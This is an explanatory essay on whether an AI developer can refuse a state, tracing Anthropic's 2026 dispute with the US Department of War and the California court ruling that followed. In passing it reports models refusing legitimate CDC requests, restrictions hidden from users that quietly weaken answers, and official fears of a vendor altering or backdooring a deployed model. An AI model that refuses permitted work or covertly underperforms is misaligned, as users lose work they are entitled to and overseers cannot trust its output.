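# Whether a Private AI Company Can Refuse a State, and How Regime Type Changes the Answer

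## What would it mean for an AI company to refuse a state?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It is a very large neural network that a developer trains on text, code and images until it can write software, analyse documents or work through long tasks with little supervision. What it has learned is stored in a file of numbers called parameters, or weights. Most frontier models run on computers that the developer owns or rents, and customers send requests over a network without receiving the file. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download the weights and run the model without its developer. The leading American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are companies, not government laboratories, and armed forces and intelligence agencies want their models.

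They want it because some of these models amount to a strategic capability, an AI capability that could change a state's military, intelligence or cyber power. Cyber is the clearest case so far. The House Republican Policy Committee's (2026) summary of a June 2026 executive order pointed to models that find unknown software flaws, write working exploits for them and run complex cyber operations with minimal human input. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) explained that, under the order, the director of the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, decides which models cross the threshold.

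A company refuses a state when it declines to supply a model, either at all or for certain uses. This happened in early 2026, when Anthropic declined to drop two limits on how the US Department of War could use its Claude models.

### Why the models are in private hands

Nuclear weapons never raised the problem of a company refusing a state in this form, because the US government built the bomb itself and Congress made sure that nobody else would own one. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made a new Atomic Energy Commission the sole owner of every plant that could produce enough fissionable material for a weapon. The Commission also took ownership of all fissionable material in the country and compensated previous holders. The Act revoked patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or weapons, and required inventors to report such inventions, generally within sixty days.

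The Commission could still hire private firms to run its plants, under frequent inspection. A firm could presumably turn the contract down, but it could not keep the plant or the plutonium, so the 1946 settlement left companies almost nothing to withhold. In 1964 Congress again allowed private ownership of the material, under licence, but the state kept the weapons.

In AI, the money came from private companies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, found that the private share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Public clusters grew by a factor of 1.8 a year and private ones by 2.7. In a separate count, Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025.

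The reason is mostly commercial. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), noted that developers recoup much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, and that investors in data centres are counting on a roughly global market. A government that took frontier models for itself would lose that market, and somebody would have to replace the lost revenue.

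People disagree about how far the nuclear comparison applies. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, published in March 2026, technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have had every incentive to destroy the company. Thompson granted that current models do not rival the military, but his argument is about where the technology is heading. It is also about Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had himself compared selling advanced AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

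The usual alternative to comparing AI with nuclear weapons is to compare it with electricity or computing, general inputs that armies depend on and that stayed largely in private hands. The nuclear comparison seems to fit the stakes of AI better than it fits how a state could control it. A state could monopolise plutonium by owning a few plants that had no other customers, but a frontier model is a commercial product in daily use, and a thief or a licensee can copy the file.

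### Five ways to refuse

People say "refuse" of several quite different acts, and a state's grievance depends a good deal on which one the company has committed.

The quietest way for a company to refuse a state is not to bid on its contracts. Because the company never becomes a supplier, the state loses nothing it had, and outsiders may not notice the refusal.

A company can also sell to the state with use restrictions, which are contract terms that forbid certain uses. Anthropic's contracts excluded mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War instead wanted an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits. Use restrictions are weaker than they look because the company has to learn of a breach before it can object, and in classified work it may never find out.

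A developer can get round that weakness by training the model to decline certain tasks, or by putting filters around it, which has much the same effect. The refusal then happens request by request, and nobody at the company needs to know what the customer asked. It can also be hidden from the user. Evans (2026) reported that Anthropic's June 2026 models came with measures that made them less effective on requests about building frontier language models, and that users would not be able to see these measures. The same technique would work on military requests. A hidden version ought to bother a military buyer far more than an open one, because an officer who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether the model is incapable of a better one or the company has restricted it. Undoing this kind of refusal also takes skilled work, so a state that wants it removed has to ask for engineering as well as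 access.

Withdrawal differs from other kinds of refusal because the customer has already built things on the service. A company can withdraw a hosted model very quickly. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the company received a government order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both for every customer. Anthropic was obeying a state, but it would disable access in the same way to refuse one. This may work less well where a model runs inside a government's own classified systems, and a company cannot disable copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

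Finally, a developer can withhold a model from everyone. The nearest real case is Mythos, which Anthropic described as too powerful for general release and gave to a handful of partners under Project Glasswing. This was not strictly a refusal of the state, since Anthropic and OpenAI were choosing government agencies as well as companies for early access. If a company kept a model from both the public and the government, outsiders would struggle to detect this. The government would also find it hard to take offence, since the company would be treating it like any other customer.

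### What a state can do in return

A state's mildest response to a refusal is substitution, which means replacing the supplier with a rival, an open-weight model or a system of the state's own. On the day the US government moved to cut off Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models into classified settings. If substitution is that easy, the refusal loses the company a contract and causes the state some inconvenience.

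Building its own system would be the slower option for a government, as the computing figures above suggest. It would start with the public sector's small and shrinking share of the hardware, and it would have to compete for staff with the companies it was trying to do without.

A state excludes a company when it stops buying from the company altogether or bars its contractors from using the company's product on state work. This goes further than switching to a competitor. The United States can do this by designating a company a supply-chain risk, which means finding that the company endangers national-security systems.

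A penalty is a harm that the state imposes for the refusal, beyond declining to buy. It can be hard to distinguish from exclusion. When Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced the designation of Anthropic, he declared that no military contractor could do any commercial business with the company. Keeping Claude out of military work would have been exclusion, but Hegseth's ban would have affected the cloud companies that host Claude for everybody else. Thompson, who has little sympathy for Anthropic's position, thought the ban went further than the law allowed.

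Compulsion is a legal order, or a threat with the same effect, that makes a company supply what it has declined to. According to Anthropic, the department threatened to force the removal of the model's safeguards by using the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

The state can also seize the weights, the computers or the whole company. Congress did something like this to privately held fissionable material in 1946. Unlike plutonium, which keeps its value whoever holds it, a seized model needs a great many chips to run on and engineers, who can resign, to maintain it and train the next one.

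All of these assume that the company decides who gets its model and the state is asking, which was only partly true in the United States for part of 2026. Two weeks after the June order against Anthropic, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that OpenAI would offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved, and that the government had let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) reported that by July the White House was choosing which companies and other organizations could use the newest models, though an official denied that it approves private releases.

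The government's stated concern was security, not anyone's refusal to sell. But a state that can block a company's sales can use that power to pressure the company if it refuses to supply the state. If Ball is right that developers earn back their costs in a few months, even a short delay is expensive.

### Regime type, and two kinds of state power

Whether a company can resist this pressure might depend on how the state is governed. Political scientists measure regime type by several separate features, and the ones that matter most here are elections, independent courts, legal limits on the executive, and a free press. Courts can suspend an order, a legislature can decline to give the executive the power it wants, and reporters can make a private threat public. Elections let voters remove a government that bullies companies, but they also give that government its best argument for being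 obeyed.

Sorting countries into democracies and autocracies loses most of this. The V-Dem Institute, a research centre at the University of Gothenburg, scores the parts separately with the help of thousands of country experts. Its latest survey, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), uses four classes. It counts 31 liberal democracies, where courts and legislatures check the executive; 56 electoral democracies, where elections are free but those checks are weaker; 57 electoral autocracies, including Russia; and 35 closed autocracies, including China. It places 21 countries in a grey zone because they are so close to the line between democracy and autocracy.

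Classifying countries only as democracies or autocracies would miss the recent change in the United States. V-Dem moved it from liberal to electoral democracy for 2025, the first time in over fifty years that it had not counted as liberal. Its elections scored about as well as before, but its score for legislative constraints on the executive fell by a third in a single year, to its lowest in over a century. These scores are expert judgements about very recent events, so the exact size of the drop is somewhat uncertain. The drop matters here because a company that refused the government would rely partly on Congress to constrain the executive.

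A second reason to be careful with words like "strong state" is that people often mix up two meanings of state power, which the sociologist Michael Mann separated in *The autonomous power of the state* (1984). Despotic power is the range of actions a state's rulers can take without routine, institutionalised negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions across the territory. Mann illustrates despotic power with the Red Queen, who shouts "off with his head" and gets her way at once, provided the victim is within reach. A modern tax office has infrastructural power because it can take a share of nearly everyone's wages at source, but its officials cannot order anyone's execution. Combining high and low levels of each power gives four ideal types of state.

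| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal (medieval European states) | Bureaucratic (modern capitalist democracies) |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial (ancient Egypt, Rome) | Authoritarian (Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, roughly) |

A state has despotic power over an AI company if officials can demand a model without going through a contract, a statute or a judge. It has infrastructural power if they can then find the weights, run them, have someone retrain them, and keep the model working the following year. A government could have one power without much of the other. Mann suspected that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union gave up some infrastructural power in exchange for their despotic power, and noted that neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as "despotically weak" Britain did.

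He also thought that democratic states are strong against individuals and marginal groups but weak against dominant groups. It isn't obvious whether an AI developer counts as marginal or dominant. Anthropic has customers all over the world and a product the military wanted badly enough to fight over, but it rents its computers from companies that hold military contracts.

The thesis to test is that democracies allow a private company to refuse the state access to its most capable models, while authoritarian states compel the company to provide it.

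In Mann's terms, this is a claim about despotic power. Even if it is true, it may not reliably predict which governments end up with a working model.

### May it, can it, should it?

People arguing about refusal tend to mix up three questions. The legal question is whether the company may refuse or the law requires it to supply the state. The question of power is whether its refusal can remain effective once the state has bought elsewhere, punished the company or threatened worse. The ethical question is whether the company is right to refuse, given that nobody elected its executives and that officials can lawfully order terrible things.

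Thompson is clear about which of these he is answering. He argues that no government will tolerate an independent centre of power on that scale, whatever anyone thinks of democracy. He also quotes Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, who argues that elected leaders, not corporate executives, should decide how the military operates. Thompson agrees but treats this as a separate point. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, replying to Anthropic's critics, likewise treats Thompson's case as a charge that the company is naive, and responds separately to the charge that it is anti-democratic.

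The separation matters because the answers can differ. If Thompson is right, Anthropic was imprudent but may still have been within its rights. Luckey's objection would stand even if the company had won. A company with the law on its side can still lose its cloud hosting while it waits for a judge to rule.

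## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

### Before the dispute

The US military already relied on Claude when its dispute with Anthropic began. The fullest account of the dispute is in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), an August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in one of two lawsuits Anthropic brought. The facts in the ruling come mostly from the government's files and from sworn statements by Anthropic's staff. The government did not dispute most of these facts, but it drew very different conclusions from them.

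American intelligence and defence agencies started using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Department of War began using Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic made for national security customers and supplied through partner companies. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) lists Amazon's top-secret cloud and the AI platform of Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, as two of the supply routes. In February 2026, Claude was still one of the few models that officials could use for classified work.

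Before the dispute, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. In August the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the rest of the government, arranged to offer Claude Gov to all three branches.

Anthropic's two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, were in force throughout. Its usage policy for military customers was otherwise looser than its commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either restriction and could not see what the department asked Claude to do. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to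 the scores, and the scoring software could not block anything.

### The demand, and two kinds of reason for refusing it

Emil Michael, a former Silicon Valley executive and the under secretary of war for research and engineering, negotiated for the department. In remarks carried by Fine Day Radio, Michael said he took over the military's AI work in August 2025 and found terms in Anthropic's contracts that he considered too restrictive. That autumn the two sides were discussing GenAI.mil, a platform for giving the department's three million staff access to commercial models. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two.

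In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a separate reason for each. He accepted that weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved might prove critical to national defence, but his main objection was that current frontier models were too unreliable to run them. He also wanted oversight that did not yet exist. He had offered to work with the department on making the models more reliable, but it had not accepted.

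He objected to mass domestic surveillance on grounds of values, calling it incompatible with democracy. He argued that where it is legal, the law has not kept up with the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a capable model could combine them into a picture of each person's life across the whole population.

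The two refusals differ in how long they should last and who is qualified to make them. An objection about reliability no longer applies once the models are good enough, and the company that trained and tested them is well placed to judge when that is. An objection about surveillance grows stronger as models improve, because better models make surveillance more effective. It is also a view about what the law should be, on which an AI developer has no special expertise. An "any lawful use" clause could not have satisfied Amodei on surveillance, since his complaint was that the law allowed too much.

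Anthropic did not always separate its technical reasons for the limits from its moral ones. In an email of 15 January 2026, Amodei told the department that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", and the company also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. In court, Anthropic maintained that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Both reasons can be true, but an official who had heard the technical one could reasonably have wondered whether better engineering would ever lead Anthropic to drop the limits.

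### "Just call me"

Over about three months, Michael presented Anthropic with scenarios, first a Chinese hypersonic missile and then a drone swarm. By his account, the company offered an exception each time. He concluded that exceptions would not work because he could not predict everything the military might need.

The most disputed exchange took place in December 2025. In his account for Pirate Wires, an online magazine, Michael described a missile barrage that left ninety seconds to respond. He recalled that Anthropic's team granted this might be an exception, "but just call me every time something happens", and claimed that twenty people in the room could confirm it. In a sworn declaration, he dated the meeting to 4 December and said Anthropic's leaders required a call in real time before any exception. A defence official quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave different details,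 describing an intercontinental ballistic missile and placing the meeting in January.

An Anthropic spokesman told Albergotti that the story was "patently false" and that every draft of the contract would have allowed missile defence. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since somebody could have said "call us" in a meeting about a case that no draft specifically addressed, even though the company's written proposals allowed it. Michael gave his account under oath, unlike the spokesman. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy itself.

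Michael's basic complaint is valid even if Anthropic's account is accurate. If a contract bans a category of use and lists exceptions, either its drafters must foresee every emergency or the military must ask the vendor. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," an unnamed Pentagon official told Albergotti. Soldiers routinely work under rules with exceptions, but their own commanders grant the exceptions.

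### January: a raid and a memorandum

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Claude was used in the operation through Palantir, according to Albergotti's sources. Afterwards an Anthropic employee asked Palantir what role Claude had played. A senior Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon.

The episode alarmed Michael, who wrote that it "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic denied having expressed concern and suggested a misunderstanding. Press reports that Anthropic itself had submitted to the court did not help its position, because they described the company as raising concerns with Palantir.

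Judges have read the incident differently. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the appeals ruling in Anthropic's other lawsuit, the D.C. Circuit majority described a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in the operation, which left the department unsure that Claude would work when needed. The district court could not tell from the government's files whether the employee was asking about Claude's competence or the raid's legality or morality. Michael identified no step Anthropic took to stop the use, and before the department acted against the company, Amodei told it that Anthropic had no objection.

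Michael also wrote that the existing terms "clearly permitted" what the military had done, so it is hard to treat the episode as a real disagreement about the contract. He seems to have been worried about the attitude behind the question. A question is weak evidence that a supplier will sabotage its product, though a commander with few other models to turn to would understandably dislike hearing about the question second-hand.

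The dispute predated the raid, since the department had made its demand months earlier. Six days after the raid, the department made the demand general policy. In a memorandum of 9 January from the Department of War (2026), Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He also told the department to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not reliably do what people intend.

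The order covered every AI supplier and did not mention Anthropic, but it made compromise harder because any concession to one company would now be an exception to a standard term.

The emails between Amodei and Michael were still civil but made no progress. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quoted Michael calling the restrictions "just not workable" and offering "one more chance to align on core principles". He also rejected any distinction between defensive and offensive weapons, which ruled out one possible compromise. Amodei objected that the department's draft would "completely remove our redlines".

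By then Anthropic and the Pentagon were also arguing in public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies" and discussed the subject with the *New York Times* in February. Hegseth said his department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

### The ultimatum

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, attended, and the government did not dispute her account of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or that someone might have tampered with it.

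Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the DPA to declare the company essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported both threats the same day. Heck described them as alternatives, but a senior Pentagon official told Albergotti that Hegseth would do both.

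Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory", since one labeled Anthropic a security risk and the other labeled Claude essential to security. He was mostly right. A government could consistently believe that a product was vital and its maker unreliable, but it would then have a reason to take control of the product and little reason to stop using it. Albergotti expected the department to choose the DPA, partly because compulsion would have let Anthropic comply without appearing to give in.

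On 26 February Amodei refused, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede". He said that choosing contractors was the department's prerogative, and that if it wanted to replace Claude, Anthropic would help it switch without disrupting operations. He added that, as far as the company knew, neither restriction had slowed the military's use of Claude. If so, the department was losing little by accepting the restrictions, but Anthropic also had little evidence that they had prevented anything.

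### 27 February

At 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. Departments that depended on it, including the Department of War, would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X, accusing Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and ordering the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He also announced the ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

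Besides excluding and penalizing Anthropic, Trump and Hegseth hinted in their posts that they might compel it to cooperate. Trump warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during the phase-out, and Hegseth said it would keep supplying the department for up to six months. Amodei had offered the day before to do roughly that, so there was little left to compel.

Civilian agencies began dropping Anthropic within hours, although the dispute was over military terms. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its government AI service that day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and the director of the housing finance regulator announced that the agency was ending all use. State Department officials passed on instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". On the Saturday, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude.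 Over the following days, the Treasury removed Claude, Veterans Affairs suspended access, and the agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile issued stop-work orders.

In the messages that the district court quoted, the agencies mostly cited the president, and none gave a security reason of its own. Over a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company, worried about the possible consequences of being associated with it.

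### The government's case, and how well it holds up

Michael's four-page justification is dated Monday 2 March, the first working day after Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. Michael was still negotiating with Anthropic when he assessed the risk it posed. The Next Web noted that financial disclosures also showed that he held stock in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and a rival of Anthropic.

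Michael described a risk that had grown in stages. First Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law. It then, he claimed, asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain", a claim he later said referred to the disputed phone calls. Next it became hostile in the press, and finally it questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Besides these complaints about the company's behaviour, he raised technical fears that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a battle, or that its models might contain hidden biases or back doors.

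The argument behind the memorandum deserves to be taken seriously, whatever one thinks of its timing. Michael said in Fortune (2026) that an AI company can't "sell AI to the Department of War" and then stop the department doing "Department of War things". The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argued more carefully that a vendor that can withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if it has no intention of sabotage. The Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic increased that risk. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, described the moment when defence leaders realised how indispensable Anthropic had become and what losing access would mean.

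Evidence in the lawsuit countered the fear that Anthropic could shut Claude down on the battlefield. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, change or switch off a model running on the department's systems. Such a model does not change by itself and can be updated only by replacing it with a newly trained one. The government did not rebut this evidence. On 17 March Michael had sworn that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his second declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions.

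That remaining worry is harder to dismiss. Hegseth's January memorandum called for the newest models within thirty days of their public release, so the department would repeatedly take in Anthropic's latest training decisions, and the company trains Claude to decline certain things. Bot Mutiny quotes the D.C. Circuit's majority as observing that the department could not rely on AI systems "trapped in amber".

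The department and its cloud providers, however, test each new version on realistic tasks, and the department decides when to install it. The government produced no evidence that these tests were inadequate. Still, testers can find a restriction only if their prompts trigger it, and the hidden limits in Anthropic's June 2026 models make an undetected restriction more plausible. But this risk applies to every developer. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only ground for treating Anthropic differently was a lack of trust in the company.

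The government's best concrete example was from 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, which had stricter safeguards, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The district court found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or negligence, or that it was unhappy with the fix. The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the fact that built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion".

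The example proves that a developer's training can unintentionally get in the way of legitimate public work, but it has little to do with the two restrictions in the military contract. An "any lawful use" clause only changes what the customer may ask for, so the model could have refused the same CDC requests even with that clause in place.

### "Very close", and then Mythos

On the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, which he had reviewed with the department's lawyers. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, adding that he was running out of time. That same day, Anthropic received formal notice that it was a supply chain threat. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, published by the law firm Wiley Rein on Wiley Connect, explains that there were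 two letters, each under a different statute.

The judge took the email as a sign that the security rationale was a pretext. It is at least hard to believe that Michael considered Anthropic a saboteur when he thought he was about to sign a contract with it. One could defend the email by arguing that the danger lay in the restrictions, so a satisfactory contract would have removed it. But the government weakened this defence by later telling the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract provided, which would mean that no contract could have removed the danger.

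Any remaining chance of a deal shrank that day, when the press published a memo Amodei had written to staff on 27 February. In it he dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's new Pentagon agreement as "safety theater" and accused the department and OpenAI of lying. On 5 March, Amodei (2026) apologised for the memo's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War*. He said talks over the previous days had been productive and offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the changeover, with support from Anthropic's engineers. The same day, the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Claude from all their systems within 180 days.

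Anthropic sued on 9 March. After a judge temporarily blocked the directives, GSA restored Anthropic's products to civilian agencies on 3 April. The military exclusion lasted longer because the second designation needed a separate challenge, which Anthropic lost in September. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably rehear the case.

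Meanwhile, the government had started working with Anthropic again. Before releasing Mythos to its first outside partners in April, the company briefed senior officials at several agencies on the model, and it later gave government partners access. On 17 April, Amodei had what the company called "productive and constructive" talks with senior White House officials about working together. According to press reports from around that time, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, were already deploying it.

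The government never explained to the district court why it would seek such help from a company it considered an intolerable risk. One possible explanation is that people can check a software flaw that Mythos reports before they act on it, whereas a commander facing incoming missiles might have seconds to decide whether to trust Claude. But that would not explain why the department had ordered Claude out of all its systems, including those where staff had plenty of time to check Claude's answers.

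## May the US government penalise a company for refusing?

US law lets the government stop buying from a company whose terms it dislikes. It is less clear whether officials may also label the company a security risk for insisting on those terms. Two federal courts gave Anthropic opposite answers within a month in 2026. The judges disagreed about some of the facts and applied different statutes.

### Two statutes, two courts

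Hegseth's determination of 3 March relied on two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code lets the secretary of war exclude a supplier from the military's most sensitive computer systems. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives a similar power to the heads of federal agencies. In its brief to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, Anthropic (2026) described a separate designation under each law. It had to challenge them in different courts because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole power to review exclusions under section 4713, while a challenge under section 3252 starts in an ordinary trial court. Anthropic filed one case in Washington and one in California on the same day.

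Congress passed section 3252 in 2010 because it feared that a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The department's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Officials have seldom used the 2018 Act, which defines "supply chain risk" more broadly. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, said the department chose this "rarely used" statute when it could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

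| | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| The target | A national security system | Information technology that the Act covers |
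| The result | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" its function | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its function |
| Warning the supplier first | Not in the statute | Required, unless national security makes the matter urgent |
| Less intrusive measures | The secretary must find that none is reasonably available | The agency head must find the same |

An American company with a Top Secret clearance is hard to describe as "an adversary", but it is certainly "any person", so under the 2018 Act the argument shifts from who the supplier is to what it might do. "Subvert" suggests undermining something, but "manipulate" can mean either tampering with something deceitfully or operating it with skill. The judges in Washington disagreed about which meaning Congress intended.

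### The California judgment

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case in the federal district court, blocked the government's measures in March while the case went on, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She reviewed Trump's order to every agency, Hegseth's announcement on X and the formal designation under section 3252.

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing protected speech. A company that alleges retaliation must show that it engaged in such speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

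The government argued that a contract negotiation involves no protected speech. Lin disagreed, citing a 2018 Supreme Court ruling that bargaining between a government and a union can raise matters of great public concern. Anthropic had explained to the department and the public why it thought military AI needed limits, and she considered that among the most strongly protected kinds of speech. The government did not dispute that its measures would deter others. Lin relied on the officials' own words as evidence of their motive. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in a post, and Michael had complained in a memorandum that the company had "opted to publicly spat" with the department. They had also announced the punishment on social media before the formal process began, which made little sense to her except as a way to make an example of Anthropic.

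The harder issue was whether the department would have treated a company the same way if it had refused without speaking publicly. The government insisted that it would. Lin answered that the department had worked under the same restrictions for two years and nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern until the argument reached the press. This is a good point but not conclusive, because the department began demanding "all lawful uses" only in autumn 2025. Its earlier tolerance is weak evidence of how it would respond to a refusal of the new demand. Hegseth also made the designation depend on whether Anthropic accepted the clause, in an ultimatum he delivered two days before Amodei publicly refused. But in his memorandum, Michael counted Anthropic's hostility in the press as part of the risk, which is hard to read as a complaint about a contract term.

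Courts usually give the government more freedom when it acts as an employer or a customer. They weigh a contractor's speech against the government's interest in running its operations well, under a test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968). Lin held that the test did not apply because officials had gone far beyond the powers of a customer, who can end its own contract but cannot order other companies to stop dealing with the supplier. The government's lawyer conceded that the test covered only decisions about contractual relationships. Lin added that Anthropic would have won under that test too, because the measures were much broader than any plausible response to the stated risk.

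The First Amendment also limits the government when it is only a customer. Lin asked the lawyer whether officials could end a contract purely to stop public criticism of the president. The lawyer would not answer yes or no. Lin wrote in her ruling that earlier cases had already settled that they could not.

#### Due process, the statute and the reasons given

The Fifth Amendment requires fair procedure before the government takes away certain interests. Reputation is protected in this way only when the damage to it comes with the loss of a legal right. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 1971 to a law that let officials post the names of "excessive" drinkers and barred others from selling them liquor. Lin found that Anthropic had lost its good name and its right to compete for federal work without any warning of the case against it. Anthropic could have corrected Michael's mistaken fear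 of interference during an operation if it had seen the memorandum. Lin saw no urgency that justified withholding notice, because the department itself decides when to install a new model.

Lin read section 3252 as covering covert acts and hacks. Michael had written that Anthropic's "unreasonably restrictive terms" met the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. She replied that a vendor does not become a potential adversary because it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". Hegseth had also skipped safeguards that Congress and the department had set up as a substitute for a hearing. He declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but neither the government's files nor the six identical letters he sent to congressional committees discussed any. The department's rules required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating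 the contract, wrote it instead.

The government barely defended Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. It conceded that no statute authorised the ban and asked Lin to assume that Hegseth had not meant what he wrote. She declined, partly because the department could enforce the ban quietly by not renewing contracts with companies that ignored it.

Lin also found the designation "arbitrary and capricious", the usual standard for setting aside a poorly justified agency decision. She contrasted the haste of Michael's memorandum with the six weeks an agency had spent reconsidering a policy its leaders already wanted to end, in a case where the Supreme Court accepted the reconsideration. The only security document from before the announcement was a contractor's background report on Anthropic, which was dated two days after the ultimatum and contained no evidence of the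 risks Michael described.

#### The claim Anthropic lost

Anthropic also argued that neither the Constitution nor any statute gave the president power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin rejected this argument. Under Supreme Court precedent, a president who exceeds statutory authority does not automatically violate the Constitution, and Anthropic had mentioned the relevant contracting laws only in passing. Anthropic also had not shown that Trump clearly went beyond whatever background authority a president has over the executive branch.

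This loss matters, though the judgment treats it briefly. Lin found Trump's order unlawful because it was retaliatory and came without fair procedure. Her ruling would not clearly forbid a president from giving the same order after a hearing and for reasons unrelated to speech.

The judge set aside the designation and Hegseth's directive and permanently barred the agencies from carrying out the challenged measures. She found that eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, had issued unlawful orders to stop using Claude. Five other agencies, including NASA and Veterans Affairs, won on that claim because the files showed only interim steps. The government could still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

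### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

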